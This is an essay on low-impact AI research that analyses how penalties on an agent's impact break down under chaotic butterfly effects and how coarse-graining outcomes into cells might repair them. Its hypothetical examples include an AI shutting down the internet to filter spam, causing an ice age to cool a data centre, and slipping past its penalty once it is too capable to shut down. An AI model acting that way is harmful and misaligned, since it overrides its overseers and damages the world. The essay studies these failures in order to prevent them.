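# Coarse-graining outcomes to keep butterfly effects out of measures of impact and optimization

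## Impact, optimization and the trouble with exact states

An impact measure is a number for how much an agent's action changes the world compared with some other course of events. AI safety researchers want such a measure because it might make a badly chosen goal harmless, since a system penalized for every change it causes has a reason to finish its task and leave everything else alone. The hard part is deciding what counts as a change. If any difference in the exact position and motion of a particle counts, all actions get about the same score, because in a chaotic world almost any action eventually alters the position and motion of nearly every particle in the atmosphere. One remedy is to sort possible worlds into groups and ignore the differences within each group.

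Measures of optimization have a similar problem, because they also depend on what counts as one outcome. Unlike impact measures, they require a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. An agent scores higher when a smaller share of the possible outcomes ranks at least as high as the one it reached.

### A task and a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from simple goals such as "filter spam in this account". A weak system pursues that goal in the way its owner meant. A very powerful one could also achieve it by shutting down the internet. Its designers might add a list of forbidden side effects, but the list has to grow with the system's power, and they will forget things. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a penalty on change in general. The agent maximizes

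U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ is a scaling factor that sets how much a unit of impact costs in units of the task. Suppose a clean inbox is worth u = 1, an untouched one u = 0, and μ = 1. A plan that cleans the inbox with an impact of 0.1 then scores 0.9, and a plan that cleans it by disabling the internet, with an impact of 50, scores −49. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on u and none on R, so that no gain on the task can pay for an unlimited amount of damage. Armstrong had described much the same double objective, a utility to maximize and an impact penalty to minimize, in a 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*.

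R compares the world with a *baseline*, the course of events that would count as no impact. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the event that the signal arrives and ¬X for the event that it doesn't. Informally, low impact then means that the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X. Other authors use a baseline in which the agent is running but does nothing.

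The standard first test for such a penalty involves a vase. In Daniel Filan's version, from *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a system has to cross a room with a vase on the shortest path. The system should walk around the vase, although the task doesn't mention it. Almost every proposed method passes this test, but Filan's version leaves out the air in a real room, which the system would disturb whichever path it took.

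### Microstates, cells and distances

A *microstate* is a complete physical description of the world at one moment. For the air in a room, treated classically, it lists the position and momentum of every molecule. A *macro-variable* is a quantity that has the same value in many microstates. The room's average temperature is one example, since an enormous number of molecular arrangements give 20 degrees.

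*Coarse-graining* means sorting possible worlds into groups and treating all the worlds in a group as the same. For example, suppose a world consists of four coins on a tray. Its microstates are the sixteen possible sequences of heads and tails, and the number of heads is a macro-variable. Sorting the sequences by their number of heads gives five groups, or *cells*, which contain 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 sequences.

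Comparing the world with its baseline usually means comparing two probability distributions, because nobody knows exactly what will happen in either case. One common yardstick is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If we record only whether it rains tomorrow, and the chance of rain is 30% with the agent switched off and 35% with it switched on, the distance between the two distributions is 0.05. The maximum distance is 1, which occurs when some event is certain under one distribution and impossible under the other.

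The measured size of a change depends on how outcomes are grouped into cells. Suppose the coins would certainly lie heads, heads, tails, tails without the agent, and certainly lie heads, tails, heads, tails with it. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum, if each microstate is its own cell, but 0 if microstates with the same number of heads share a cell.

### How small differences grow

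In most everyday systems a small push has a small effect. In a chaotic system the effect multiplies. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, ran into this in 1961: Campbell (2025), in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon—but not how you think*, recounts how he reran a weather model with one input rounded from .506127 to .506 and got a dramatically different forecast. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the textbook law for a difference that starts at size δ₀:

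δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt)

Here t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A difference therefore takes a time of about (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀) to reach a threshold Δ. Because this time depends logarithmically on δ₀, making the initial disturbance a thousand times smaller only delays the eventual disturbance by a fixed amount, so acting gently does not ensure a low impact.

*Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (Palmer, 2023) repeats a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that illustrates how fast small differences grow. The calculation treats air molecules as hard balls. A slight error in one ball's direction makes it hit the next ball slightly off the expected point, and each collision magnifies the error about a thousandfold because the balls travel far between collisions relative to their size. If a butterfly on a planet in the Andromeda galaxy moves its wing by a centimetre,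 the change in its gravitational pull alters the angle of a molecule's first collision on Earth by about 10⁻⁹⁰. Thirty collisions magnify this error by a factor of 10⁹⁰, which brings it to order 1, and the molecule's direction is then unrelated to the direction it would otherwise have had.

The factor of a thousand may be too high, but the exact factor hardly matters. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics*, uses a cautious factor of ten per collision, which would raise Palmer's thirty collisions to ninety. Givental also estimates that a molecule in air at room temperature collides about five billion times a second, so ninety collisions take less than twenty billionths of a second.

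The weather takes longer to change. Palmer allows a couple of weeks before the disturbed molecules make a large-scale weather pattern uncertain. Lorenz (1972) says in *Predictability*, his talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, that small errors in the broad weather pattern double in about three days. Errors in fine details, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less and then cause errors in the broad pattern. So no single λ describes the whole process. Valadão and colleagues stress that the exponential law holds only while a difference stays very small, and that in turbulent flow the growth rate depends on the scale. They also quote Lorenz's stronger conjecture of 1969, that in some fluids two nearly identical states come to differ "as greatly as randomly chosen states" within a finite time, however small the initial error.

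Whether a literal butterfly can do this to the weather is still in dispute. Lorenz left the question open, and Campbell quotes the atmospheric scientist Roger Pielke Sr., who answers it with a categorical no. The dispute makes little difference to a measure defined on exact states, since the molecules end up in different places whether or not there is a tornado, but it matters more for a measure that counts storms.

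Many large-scale patterns also stay stable under chaos. Lorenz proposed that over the years minuscule disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change their order. Hammett, in introductory notes on chaos, likewise writes that butterflies cannot make it snow in New York in July, but might make it rain there on the 28th instead of the 30th. Because small disturbances can change the date of a particular shower without changing the July climate, macro-variables look like a way to keep butterfly effects out of measures of impact and optimization.

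### Why the penalty stops mattering

Eliezer Yudkowsky's page *Low impact*, written for Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, is the classic statement of the problem for impact measures. Yudkowsky begins with the most obvious definition of R, the number of things that an action causally affects. Moving a thumb shifts its atoms, and their gravity pulls slightly on atoms across the galaxy. Even considering a plan has some effect on everything a light signal from the agent's hardware could ever reach, because its transistors move electrons when they switch. If R counts affected particles, every action therefore gets the same maximum count.

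Call that maximum M. For any two actions a and b,

U(a) − U(b) = [u(a) − μM] − [u(b) − μM] = u(a) − u(b)

The penalty cancels, so the agent ranks its options as it would with no penalty, and raising μ makes no difference.

Yudkowsky also considers a less crude alternative to the count, in which R measures how far things move. It would be the expected movement of all atoms relative to where they would have been had the agent taken some privileged null action. A distant atom displaced by an immeasurably small amount would then add almost nothing to the total. This works for a solid object such as a vase but not for air. Once a molecule's path with the action has lost all connection with its path without the action, the average gap between the two positions depends on how much space the molecule can move through and no longer on what the agent did.

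Total variation distance also fails on exact states, even without chaos. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that every exact world either contains the running AI or does not, so each has probability zero given X or probability zero given ¬X. The distance is therefore 1 however the AI behaves, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they call the standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is infinite.

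Filan turned Yudkowsky's worry into a test case called "Chaotic Weather". A system on Earth is meant to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or cause a new ice age, which cools the data centre more efficiently. Filan stipulates that the ice age changes the positions and momenta of the air molecules by the same amount as ordinary cooling does. If the baseline is a world in which nobody turned the system on, even the idle system disturbs the air by running, and all three options displace the molecules equally.

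To see what the agent does, suppose the task score is 0 for doing nothing, 0.9 for normal cooling and 1 for the ice age.

| Option | Task score u | U if the baseline is "never switched on" | U if the baseline is "switched on but idle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 − μM | 0 |
| Cool normally | 0.9 | 0.9 − μM | 0.9 − μM |
| Cause an ice age | 1 | 1 − μM | 1 − μM |

With the first baseline, the agent causes the ice age for every value of μ. With the second, doing nothing matches the baseline exactly and incurs no penalty, so the agent never acts when μM exceeds 1. When μM is below 1, it causes the ice age. No value of μ makes it cool the data centre normally, which is the only answer Filan accepts.

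In a measure based on exact states, it is reasonable to stipulate that the two kinds of cooling disturb the air equally, even though an ice age surely changes the atmosphere more. Givental puts the average speed of an air molecule at room temperature at about 500 metres a second. Speed is proportional to the square root of absolute temperature, so cooling the air by ten degrees slows the average molecule by only about 8 metres a second, while the random reshuffling that follows any action changes individual velocities by hundreds. The ice age might even score as having slightly less impact, because slower molecules differ less from their counterparts in the baseline world, so a sum of squared velocity differences would be a percent or two lower.

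Yudkowsky points out that if the agent is going to rearrange all the air in the atmosphere anyway, the measure doesn't discourage it from rearranging the air to suit itself, for instance by steering lightning onto a target. Filan suggests ignoring the momenta of individual molecules and counting average momenta over regions, or else finding the features that people use to describe the world. Regional averages would register an ice age, though a companion case about redirected hurricanes suggests that choosing the averages is less simple than it sounds.

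### A failure that may arrive late

Yudkowsky warns that this defect might not show up in testing. Early in its development, an agent may have a simple model of the world in which its actions affect only a few objects. The penalty then separates careful plans from destructive ones, and the agent behaves well. Later the agent learns enough physics to see that all its actions affect everything in their future. The same formula now gives every plan about the same penalty, so it no longer restrains the agent. Yudkowsky adds that this might happen only after the agent has become too intelligent to shut down.

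*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) compares physics-based simulations of the atmosphere with forecasting models that learned from data. In the simulations, tiny disturbances grow rapidly and level off after a finite time. None of the learned models reproduces this, although some forecast more accurately than was long thought possible. The learned models still show some chaos. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that errors in one of them, GraphCast, double about once a day from the third day on, but that it lacks the fast early growth at small scales seen in high-resolution physical models. Neither study concerns impact penalties, but an agent that planned with a model of this kind would probably underestimate how quickly its smallest disturbances spread. A penalty on disturbing the air could then appear to work until the agent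 was given a better model of the atmosphere.

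## Sorting possible worlds into cells and comparing their probabilities

Armstrong's 2012 post proposes a fix for a penalty that reaches its maximum whatever the agent does. It groups possible worlds that differ only in details nobody cares about into one cell, then compares how likely that cell is with and without the agent. Armstrong's guiding rule was that similar worlds should be similarly likely whether or not anyone builds the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein later turned this rule into a formula.

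### Why exact worlds cannot be matched

The comparison depends on X, the event that the start signal arrives. In the 2012 post, the signal was the source code of a second AI. A master AI wrote the code, and a random event either let it through or erased it. The paper replaces the code with a simple switch-on signal.

The designers want X to be almost certain, since they built the AI to use it. This doesn't weaken the comparison, because a conditional probability such as P(rain | ¬X) does not depend on how likely ¬X is. But if the machine failed to start, people would probably try again, and the baseline world would then contain a running AI. Armstrong and Levinstein point to possible patches for this without working them out. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box that hides whether it is running, so that any visible difference comes from its decisions and not from people's reactions to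 its existence.

Exact worlds still defeat the comparison, because none of them is possible both given X and given ¬X. The formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence shows where its infinite value comes from:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log[P(w) / Q(w)]

If P is the distribution given ¬X and Q the distribution given X, every term with a nonzero numerator has a zero denominator. A cell that contains some worlds with the AI and some without it can have positive probability under both distributions, so its two probabilities can be compared.

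### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein call their method "twenty billion questions". For each possible world w, a *world vector* V_w lists the values of a great many chosen variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The 2012 post had proposed the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. Continuous quantities need sorting into bins, for example by rounding air pressure to the nearest unit. Two worlds v and w then count as equivalent when their vectors agree in every entry:

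v ≅ w if and only if V_v = V_w

This relation divides the possible worlds into cells that do not overlap. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any one cell:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here P(V_w | X) is the probability that all the variables take the values they have in w, given that the AI starts. R compares probabilities, not actual outcomes, so a breakfast that unpredictably tips a close election need not count as an impact, and neither need an unforeseeable storm.

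The AI estimates both probabilities from its own model of the world, so nobody has to measure variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka. The designers also don't have to define the variables perfectly. For example, they could define the closing numbers of the stock exchange as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but the definition would still sort worlds in the same way given X and given ¬X. A goal such as "keep the stock market healthy" would need a much more precise definition, because an AI would pursue whatever a loose one picked out.

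Armstrong and Levinstein want millions if not billions of variables, as varied as possible, because they think an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of them. They expect each added variable to make a harmful loophole harder to find, since a plan has to satisfy all the constraints at once. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so three hundred yes-or-no questions give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cells, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to any values, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains that control.

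The list must leave out variables such as the AI's own electricity consumption, which differs between X and ¬X almost regardless of what the AI does. Including it would again put worlds with the AI and worlds without it into separate cells. The whole county's consumption is acceptable, as long as the AI's share is too small to stand out from ordinary fluctuations.

### A penalty on three variables

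A small example shows how the formula works. Suppose that the list contains three yes-or-no questions about a date one year from now:

- Is the air pressure in Dhaka above its median?
- Is the night at the South Pole brighter than its median?
- Did the Shanghai index close higher than the day before?

Without the agent, each answer is "yes" with probability one half, independently of the others, so each of the eight cells has a probability of 0.125.

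The agent's task is to filter spam. Careful filtering raises the chance of a higher close in Shanghai from 50% to 51%. The four cells with a higher close rise to 0.25 × 0.51 = 0.1275 and the other four fall to 0.1225, so R = 0.0025. Shutting down the internet closes the exchange, so the third answer is always "no". Four cells fall to zero and the other four double to 0.25, so R = 0.125. If the agent took over the planet and held all three answers at "yes", one cell would have a probability of 1 and R would be 0.875.

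| Plan | Task score u | R | U = u − μR, with μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter carefully | 0.9 | 0.0025 | 0.875 |
| Shut down the internet | 1 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| Take over the planet | 1 | 0.875 | −7.75 |

The agent filters carefully for any μ between about 0.8 and 360. Below that range it shuts down the internet, and above that range it does nothing. In Filan's data-centre case, where the penalty was on exact states, no value of μ produced the intended behaviour.

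The safe range may be much narrower in practice. One could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and then lower it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the AI might stay idle through a million small reductions, and that the next might take μ past the safe range and make the AI dangerous. There might be no safe range, because even the news that an AI had done something useful could change AI research and economic policy, and the AI could foresee this.

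Their main remedy is to exempt the AI's output from the penalty. If the AI is going to send a message O, they arrange for a random process to have some tiny chance of producing the same message when the AI is off. The penalty then compares worlds in which the message is the same:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

*Reduced impact AI*, another of Armstrong's posts, illustrates the idea with a laser that must be aimed at a comet on course for Earth. The AI's coordinates would save the planet, but so would the same coordinates typed by chance. The rescue therefore cancels out of the comparison, and the penalty applies only to effects that don't come through the coordinates. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the penalty does not make the message itself safe.

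### Where the maximum goes wrong

Armstrong and Levinstein do not try R on a long list of variables. The calculations below are not theirs, but they use only the formula.

Suppose the world is equally likely to end up in any of N cells without the agent, and in any of N entirely different cells with it. The probability of each cell changes by 1/N, so R = 1/N, or one millionth if N is a million. Yet anyone who learned which cell the world was in would know whether the agent had been running, and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. Total variation distance can add up the changes across many cells, whereas R measures the change in one cell at a time.

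Extra variables make this worse. If the Shanghai question were the only one on the list, shutting down the internet would give R = 0.5, because the chance of a higher close would fall from 50% to zero. Each additional fifty-fifty question that the plan doesn't affect splits every cell in two and halves R. The two extra questions in the example above reduce R to 0.125, and twenty would reduce it to about 0.0000005, while the total variation distance would stay at 0.5.

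R cannot exceed the probability of the likeliest cell under either distribution. If the list includes a thousand independent fifty-fifty weather readings that the AI leaves alone, no cell has a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and R is practically zero even for a plan that kills everyone. The plan that takes over the planet and fixes *every* answer still gets a high R, because it puts all the probability on one cell. So with a long list, R can be high for an agent that fixes nearly all the variables, but it fails to detect one that ruins a few thousand of them.

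Raising μ would not compensate, because it multiplies R for both plans by the same factor. Suppose every question on a long list is fifty-fifty, so that each cell has the same probability p. Closing the exchange reduces the probability of half the cells to zero and doubles the rest, so R = p. A careful plan that nudges a thousand answers from 50% to 51% makes the cell in which all thousand go the favoured way 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely, so its R is about 400 million times that of closing the exchange. Total variation ranks the two plans in the opposite order, with about 0.25 for the nudges and 0.5 for the closure.

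The 2012 post used a formula without this defect. It summed the differences over all the cells:

Σ over cells W of |P(W | X) − P(W | ¬X)|

This is twice the total variation distance. In the case with N separate cells on each side, it equals 2, the highest possible value. It also never decreases under a *refinement*, which splits the cells of a coarse-graining into smaller ones, because the smaller cells preserve every difference visible in the larger ones.

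The sum has the opposite weakness. If a careful plan shifts each of 100,000 independent answers from 50% to 51% probability, the total variation distance is above 0.99. The maximum is 1, so a catastrophic plan could barely score worse. A long list therefore brings back the problem with exact states when an agent has slight but predictable effects on very many variables. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, but any replacement would have to avoid both problems.

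One could instead measure how much each variable's distribution changes and take the largest change. The careful nudges then score 0.01 and the closed exchange 0.5, however many variables are listed. This version probably fits the paper's stated reason for using billions of variables better than the paper's own formula does, since adding a variable can never lower the penalty. But it ignores how variables depend on each other. It can't distinguish two coins that always land the same way up from two unconnected coins, because each coin shows heads half the time in both cases.

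In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) restate the proposal in a form close to this version. They describe the world by a vector of features and suggest, as one possible penalty, the expected size of the largest gap between a feature and its baseline value. This measures the gap between outcomes rather than between probabilities. Two fair coins tossed separately have identical distributions but land differently half the time. Armstrong had warned against such a reading in a 2012 post. An AI might expect its presence to change where a hurricane strikes, but have no idea where it would strike with or without the AI. The expected gap between the two outcomes would be large, even though the AI might give any particular town the same probability of being hit in both cases. Armstrong therefore recommended estimating the two probabilities first and subtracting afterwards.

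### Comparisons without a list of measurements

Armstrong and Levinstein also look for ways to avoid listing physical variables. One is to ask how important it is to know X. If a superintelligent AI is loose in the world, its goal is the most useful fact that anyone trying to predict the future could learn. If the AI has a low impact, learning that it is on should hardly change one's expectations. They write this as

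R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ ℱ of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

where 𝒰 is a large set of utility functions, ℱ is a large set of facts compatible with both X and ¬X, and E is an expected value. The set 𝒰 should cover more or less everything that people might care about, plus some further functions in case the designers have overlooked something. It has to exclude functions that care directly about whether the AI is on, for the same reason that the AI's power use had to stay off the list of variables.

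This measure still coarse-grains outcomes. A utility function assigns the same value to an enormous number of exact worlds, so it is a macro-variable, and the measure treats worlds as the same if every function in 𝒰 assigns them the same value. The measure also uses only averages. Suppose a plan replaces a guaranteed population of eight billion with an even chance of zero or sixteen billion. If utility is the number of people, its average stays the same, so the measure would detect the gamble only if 𝒰 included a function that treats gains and losses differently.

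Armstrong's first attempt at this idea, in 2012, measured the information in X against other information about the world, without using utility functions. It ran into the butterfly effect, because to anyone tracking every particle, the species of a plant in Armstrong's garden matters as much as the name of the next US president. Armstrong noted that the idea implicitly relies on coarse-graining, in which an AI that cannot trace chaotic effects works with averages such as temperature and pressure.

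Another alternative defines low impact as being undetectable. If nobody today could tell from all the surviving evidence whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person almost certainly had little impact. *Reduced impact AI* applies this test to a slice of the future fifty years after the AI starts. Let S be the position and velocity of every particle in that slice, and B the background knowledge from before the start. The post considers the ratio

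P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B)

A ratio close to 1 means the data give almost no evidence of whether the AI ever ran. The AI cannot know S in advance, so it estimates what a hypothetical version of itself with almost unlimited time and memory would conclude from the data.

The data in S are deliberately noisy, because in a deterministic universe perfect data would allow the hypothetical reasoner to reconstruct the past and detect the AI every time. The noise makes slightly different worlds indistinguishable, so it coarse-grains them without a list of variables, but the designers still have to decide how much noise to add. When a commenter objected that any error in the amount could be catastrophic, Armstrong replied that the method is not so sensitive. He argued that after fifty years, even slight noise would hide what the AI had done inside its box, while an AI spreading across the universe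 would be detectable even in very noisy data. That is plausible for these two extremes, but for something in between, such as the quiet collapse of one country's economy, whether the reasoner could detect the AI could well depend on the amount of noise.

The paper's version gives the hypothetical reasoner a randomly chosen fraction ρ of the data. R is the smallest fraction at which the expected ratio of the two probabilities, in either direction, exceeds 10, a threshold that Armstrong and Levinstein call somewhat arbitrary. Worlds that agree on the sampled data count as the same at that stage, so the sampling is another coarse-graining. But an AI that transforms the planet leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny sample is enough to detect it and its R is small. A harmless AI has a large R, so U = u − μR would penalize it more. A working penalty would have to subtract something like 1 − R instead.

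Ratios are also risky because their denominators can come very close to zero. *Low impact* describes a proposed penalty for which this could happen in some imaginable universes. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even smaller. A likelihood ratio could lead to the same behaviour, because some future data could be possible with the AI but nearly impossible without it.

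The last alternative compares only the shapes of the two distributions, without matching individual worlds. Without a powerful AI, probability is spread over many different futures, and an AI that optimizes hard for one goal should concentrate it. The AI would therefore compare means, variances, peaks and similar features. This requires no cells, but it does require a metric for how far apart two worlds are. If that metric used exact particle positions, differences in the air would again outweigh everything else. Armstrong and Levinstein hope to find features that are similar under many natural metrics. They admit that an AI might produce a highly optimized world whose distribution happens to have a harmless-looking shape.

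They also suggest replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a bounded measure from a family called Bregman divergences, and leave open whether this would work. The simplest member of the family, the sum of squared differences in probability, is easy to check. On exact worlds the two distributions never overlap, so the sum reduces to

Σ P(w | X)² + Σ P(w | ¬X)²

The result is finite, but it depends only on how concentrated each distribution is. An AI that replaced humanity with something equally unpredictable would score no worse than an AI that did nothing.

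## When uncertainty about a chaotic system cancels a small cause

Sorting worlds into cells hides a disturbance only while it is too small to move the world into another cell. In a chaotic system, it often grows past that size. Naiff and Goel give the example of someone who lifts a finger. The moving air eventually changes the weather, the weather delays a conception by a few seconds, and the child has different genes. Any list of variables that covers people, storms or elections could then put the worlds with and without the lifted finger into different cells.

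Armstrong's penalty compares probabilities, so lifting a finger can still go unpenalized. Nobody can foresee which child will be born as a result, so lifting the finger makes no particular child noticeably more likely. Naiff and Goel conclude that an impact measure should count only predictable impact.

### Averaging first or subtracting first

The cancellation depends on following the advice in *The mathematics of reduced impact* to estimate the two probabilities before subtracting them. To put numbers on Armstrong's example of the unpredictable hurricane, suppose it will hit exactly one of 1,000 coastal towns, all equally likely. The AI's hardware disturbs the air enough to send the hurricane to an unrelated town. Let k stand for the exact state of the atmosphere, which the AI doesn't know, and let p_k be the probability that someone who knew k would give. The two ways of calculating are

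average first: | E[p_k(W | X)] − E[p_k(W | ¬X)] |

subtract first: E[ | p_k(W | X) − p_k(W | ¬X) | ]

where W is a cell and E averages over everything that k might be. Consider one town. In about one case in a thousand, the AI's presence brings it a hurricane that would have gone elsewhere, and in about as many cases it spares the town. If the AI averages first, these cases cancel and the difference is 0. If it subtracts first, they add up to about 0.002. For the coast as a whole, the total variation distance is 0 if the AI averages first. If it subtracts first, the distance is 1 whenever the hurricane hits a different town, which gives an average of 0.999.

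An AI that subtracted first would therefore receive almost the maximum penalty for any action that stirred the air, and the penalty would again cancel out when the AI compared actions. Averaging first would still penalize the AI for steering the hurricane so that one town's risk rose from 0.1% to 5%, as would subtracting first. The two calculations agree on any cell that an action only ever makes more likely, and differ when the action makes the cell more likely for some values of k and less likely for others.

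### A hurricane that depends on ten thousand coin tosses

In the comments under Armstrong's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a model of why small causes cancel. In the model, a hurricane depends on the *exclusive-or*, or parity, of a million yes-or-no events, so it forms if an odd number of them happen. One of the events is a sneeze, and adding or removing it always changes whether the hurricane forms. But if just one of the other events is a fair coin toss, the probability of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze.

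An AI might know much more than that about each event. Suppose there are n other events, independent of each other, and the AI is right about each with probability p. Call 2p − 1 the lean of an event. It is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for a certainty. The lean of an exclusive-or is the product of the separate leans, and the sneeze reverses its direction, so the sneeze shifts the probability of a hurricane by

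Δ = (2p − 1)ⁿ

With 10,000 other events and 99.9% confidence in each, Δ is 0.998 to the power of 10,000, or about 2 in a billion. Subtracting first would give 1, because the sneeze always changes the outcome.

| Confidence in each event | Shift with 10,000 other events | Shift with 1,000,000 other events |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 in a billion | less than 10⁻⁸⁶⁹ |
| 99.99% | 14% | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 99.999% | 82% | 2 in a billion |

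The commenter wedrifid pointed out that the sneeze stays informative as long as the AI has any information about every other event. This is correct, since Δ is zero only if one of the leans is exactly zero. Christiano replied that the shift falls exponentially with the number of events about which the AI lacks nearly perfect information, and that nothing important depends on the difference between 2 to the power of minus a billion and zero. The table supports Christiano for an AI with ordinary knowledge. It also shows that the protection ends abruptly. With 10,000 events, raising confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% turns a negligible effect into a large one.

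The sneeze's effect cancels because the sneeze causes a hurricane about as often as it prevents one. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, the philosopher Brett Park quotes a similar remark from Lorenz's 1972 talk, that a flap which can help to generate a tornado can equally well help to prevent one. Having many causes isn't enough for cancellation. In an election with 10,001 voters who each choose between two candidates by tossing a coin, switching one vote changes the favoured candidate's chance of winning by about 0.8%, over a million times the sneeze's effect. An extra vote never hurts the candidate who receives it, so averaging first and subtracting first give the same answer.

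Real hurricanes don't depend on whether a count of events is odd, but Christiano claimed that the argument needs only the weaker assumption that a hurricane is sensitive to enough different inputs. For a deterministic world, he appealed to Yao's XOR lemma, a theorem about computation. Roughly, if each of many bits is slightly hard to predict with limited computing power, their exclusive-or is almost impossible to predict. He did not derive either condition from the physics of the atmosphere. The parity model therefore shows how a cause can affect the outcome every time without changing its probability, but not how closely this holds for a sneeze and real weather.

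### Following one binary digit

A standard example from chaos theory, the baker's map, adds the passage of time. It acts on a square with sides of length 1, much as a baker kneads dough. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left:

(x, y) → (2x, y/2) if x < 1/2

(x, y) → (2x − 1, (y + 1)/2) if x ≥ 1/2

In binary digits the rule is simpler. Each step takes the first digit of x and puts it at the front of y:

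x = 0.x₁x₂x₃…, y = 0.y₁y₂y₃… → x = 0.x₂x₃x₄…, y = 0.x₁y₁y₂…

No digit ever disappears, so the map is deterministic and reversible. Yet a small difference in x doubles at every step.

In this example, the agent changes only the 20th digit of x, which is 0 without the agent and 1 with it. This shifts x by about a millionth of the width of the square. The first 19 digits of x are known and are the same in both cases. All the later digits of x, and all the digits of y, are random. The coarse-graining keeps only the first 10 digits of each coordinate, which gives a grid of about a million cells.

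The 20th digit moves one place forward at each step. During steps 0 to 9 it is beyond the tenth place of x, so it doesn't affect the cell and the total variation distance on the grid is 0. At step 10 it reaches the tenth place, the two starting sets occupy neighbouring cells, and the distance rises to 1, where it stays through step 29. By step 19 it is the first digit of x, so one set lies in the left half of the square and the other in the right half. At step 20 it becomes the first digit of y, and it then moves one place further back at each step. At step 29 it is in the tenth place of y, and each set consists of 512 strips alternating with the other's. At step 30 it drops below the resolution of the grid. Every digit that remains visible is random, so both sets cover the grid evenly and the distance is 0 from then on.

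When measured on exact states, the distance is 1 at every step, because the 20th digit always remains somewhere in the state, and anyone who could read it would know whether the agent had acted.

The two orders of calculation can also give different results on this map. Suppose the agent's push flips the 20th digit of x and every digit after it. Those digits are random whether or not the agent flips them, so the probabilities don't change. But each starting point differs from its disturbed version in every digit from the 20th on, so the two are in different cells at step 10 and every step after it.

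| Steps | Exact states | Grid, averaging first | Grid, subtracting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 29 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 onwards | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Using coarse cells and averaging first thus removes the long-run effects of the push, but leaves a window in which its effects are predictable and count in full. For a push a thousand times smaller, on the 30th digit, the window opens ten steps later and lasts just as long. Each halving of the cells' width and height makes the window open one step earlier and close one step later, without limit as the cells shrink towards exact states.

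The window also depends on what the AI knows. If the AI didn't know the 20th digit, flipping it would leave it as random as before, and there would be no window. An AI that knows x to 40 digits can't foresee any effect of a push on x from step 50 onwards. To gain ten more steps, it has to measure x a thousand times more precisely. Weather stations are far too imprecise to register the warmth of one transistor, so an AI using their data couldn't foresee any effect of that warmth on the weather. Cloud seeding does have a window, because it is a large enough push to change the weather in a partly predictable way.

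*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, puts the limit for weather forecasts at about 10 days for any intelligence that starts with a little uncertainty. Averages from past weather remain useful after that. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* puts the limit beyond 30 days, so the 10-day figure is disputed. Other systems have much shorter limits. Park gives the timescale of chaos as about 5 seconds for a double pendulum, and AI Impacts gives it as less than a second for networks of neurons.

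### Large effects and lasting ones

Large pushes can also disappear from the grid. If the agent flips the first digit of x, it moves the starting point by half the width of the square, but the grid shows the difference only from step 0 to step 10. A penalty computed only at step 40 would miss both this push and the tiny one, so an impact measure has to compare the two distributions at several steps, including early ones.

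Most of what people want to protect doesn't behave like the baker's map. An extinct species, for example, stays extinct. Some changes to the atmosphere also have lasting effects. Park explains that the distribution of weather states shifts with the seasons and with the chemical composition of the air. Weather that starts from different states settles into the same distribution only if these outside conditions are the same. If an agent changes the composition of the air, the distribution changes too, and the effect persists. In Filan's data-centre case, a penalty on the probabilities of regional averages would therefore still register an ice age long after the air that the idle system disturbed had stopped affecting the penalty.

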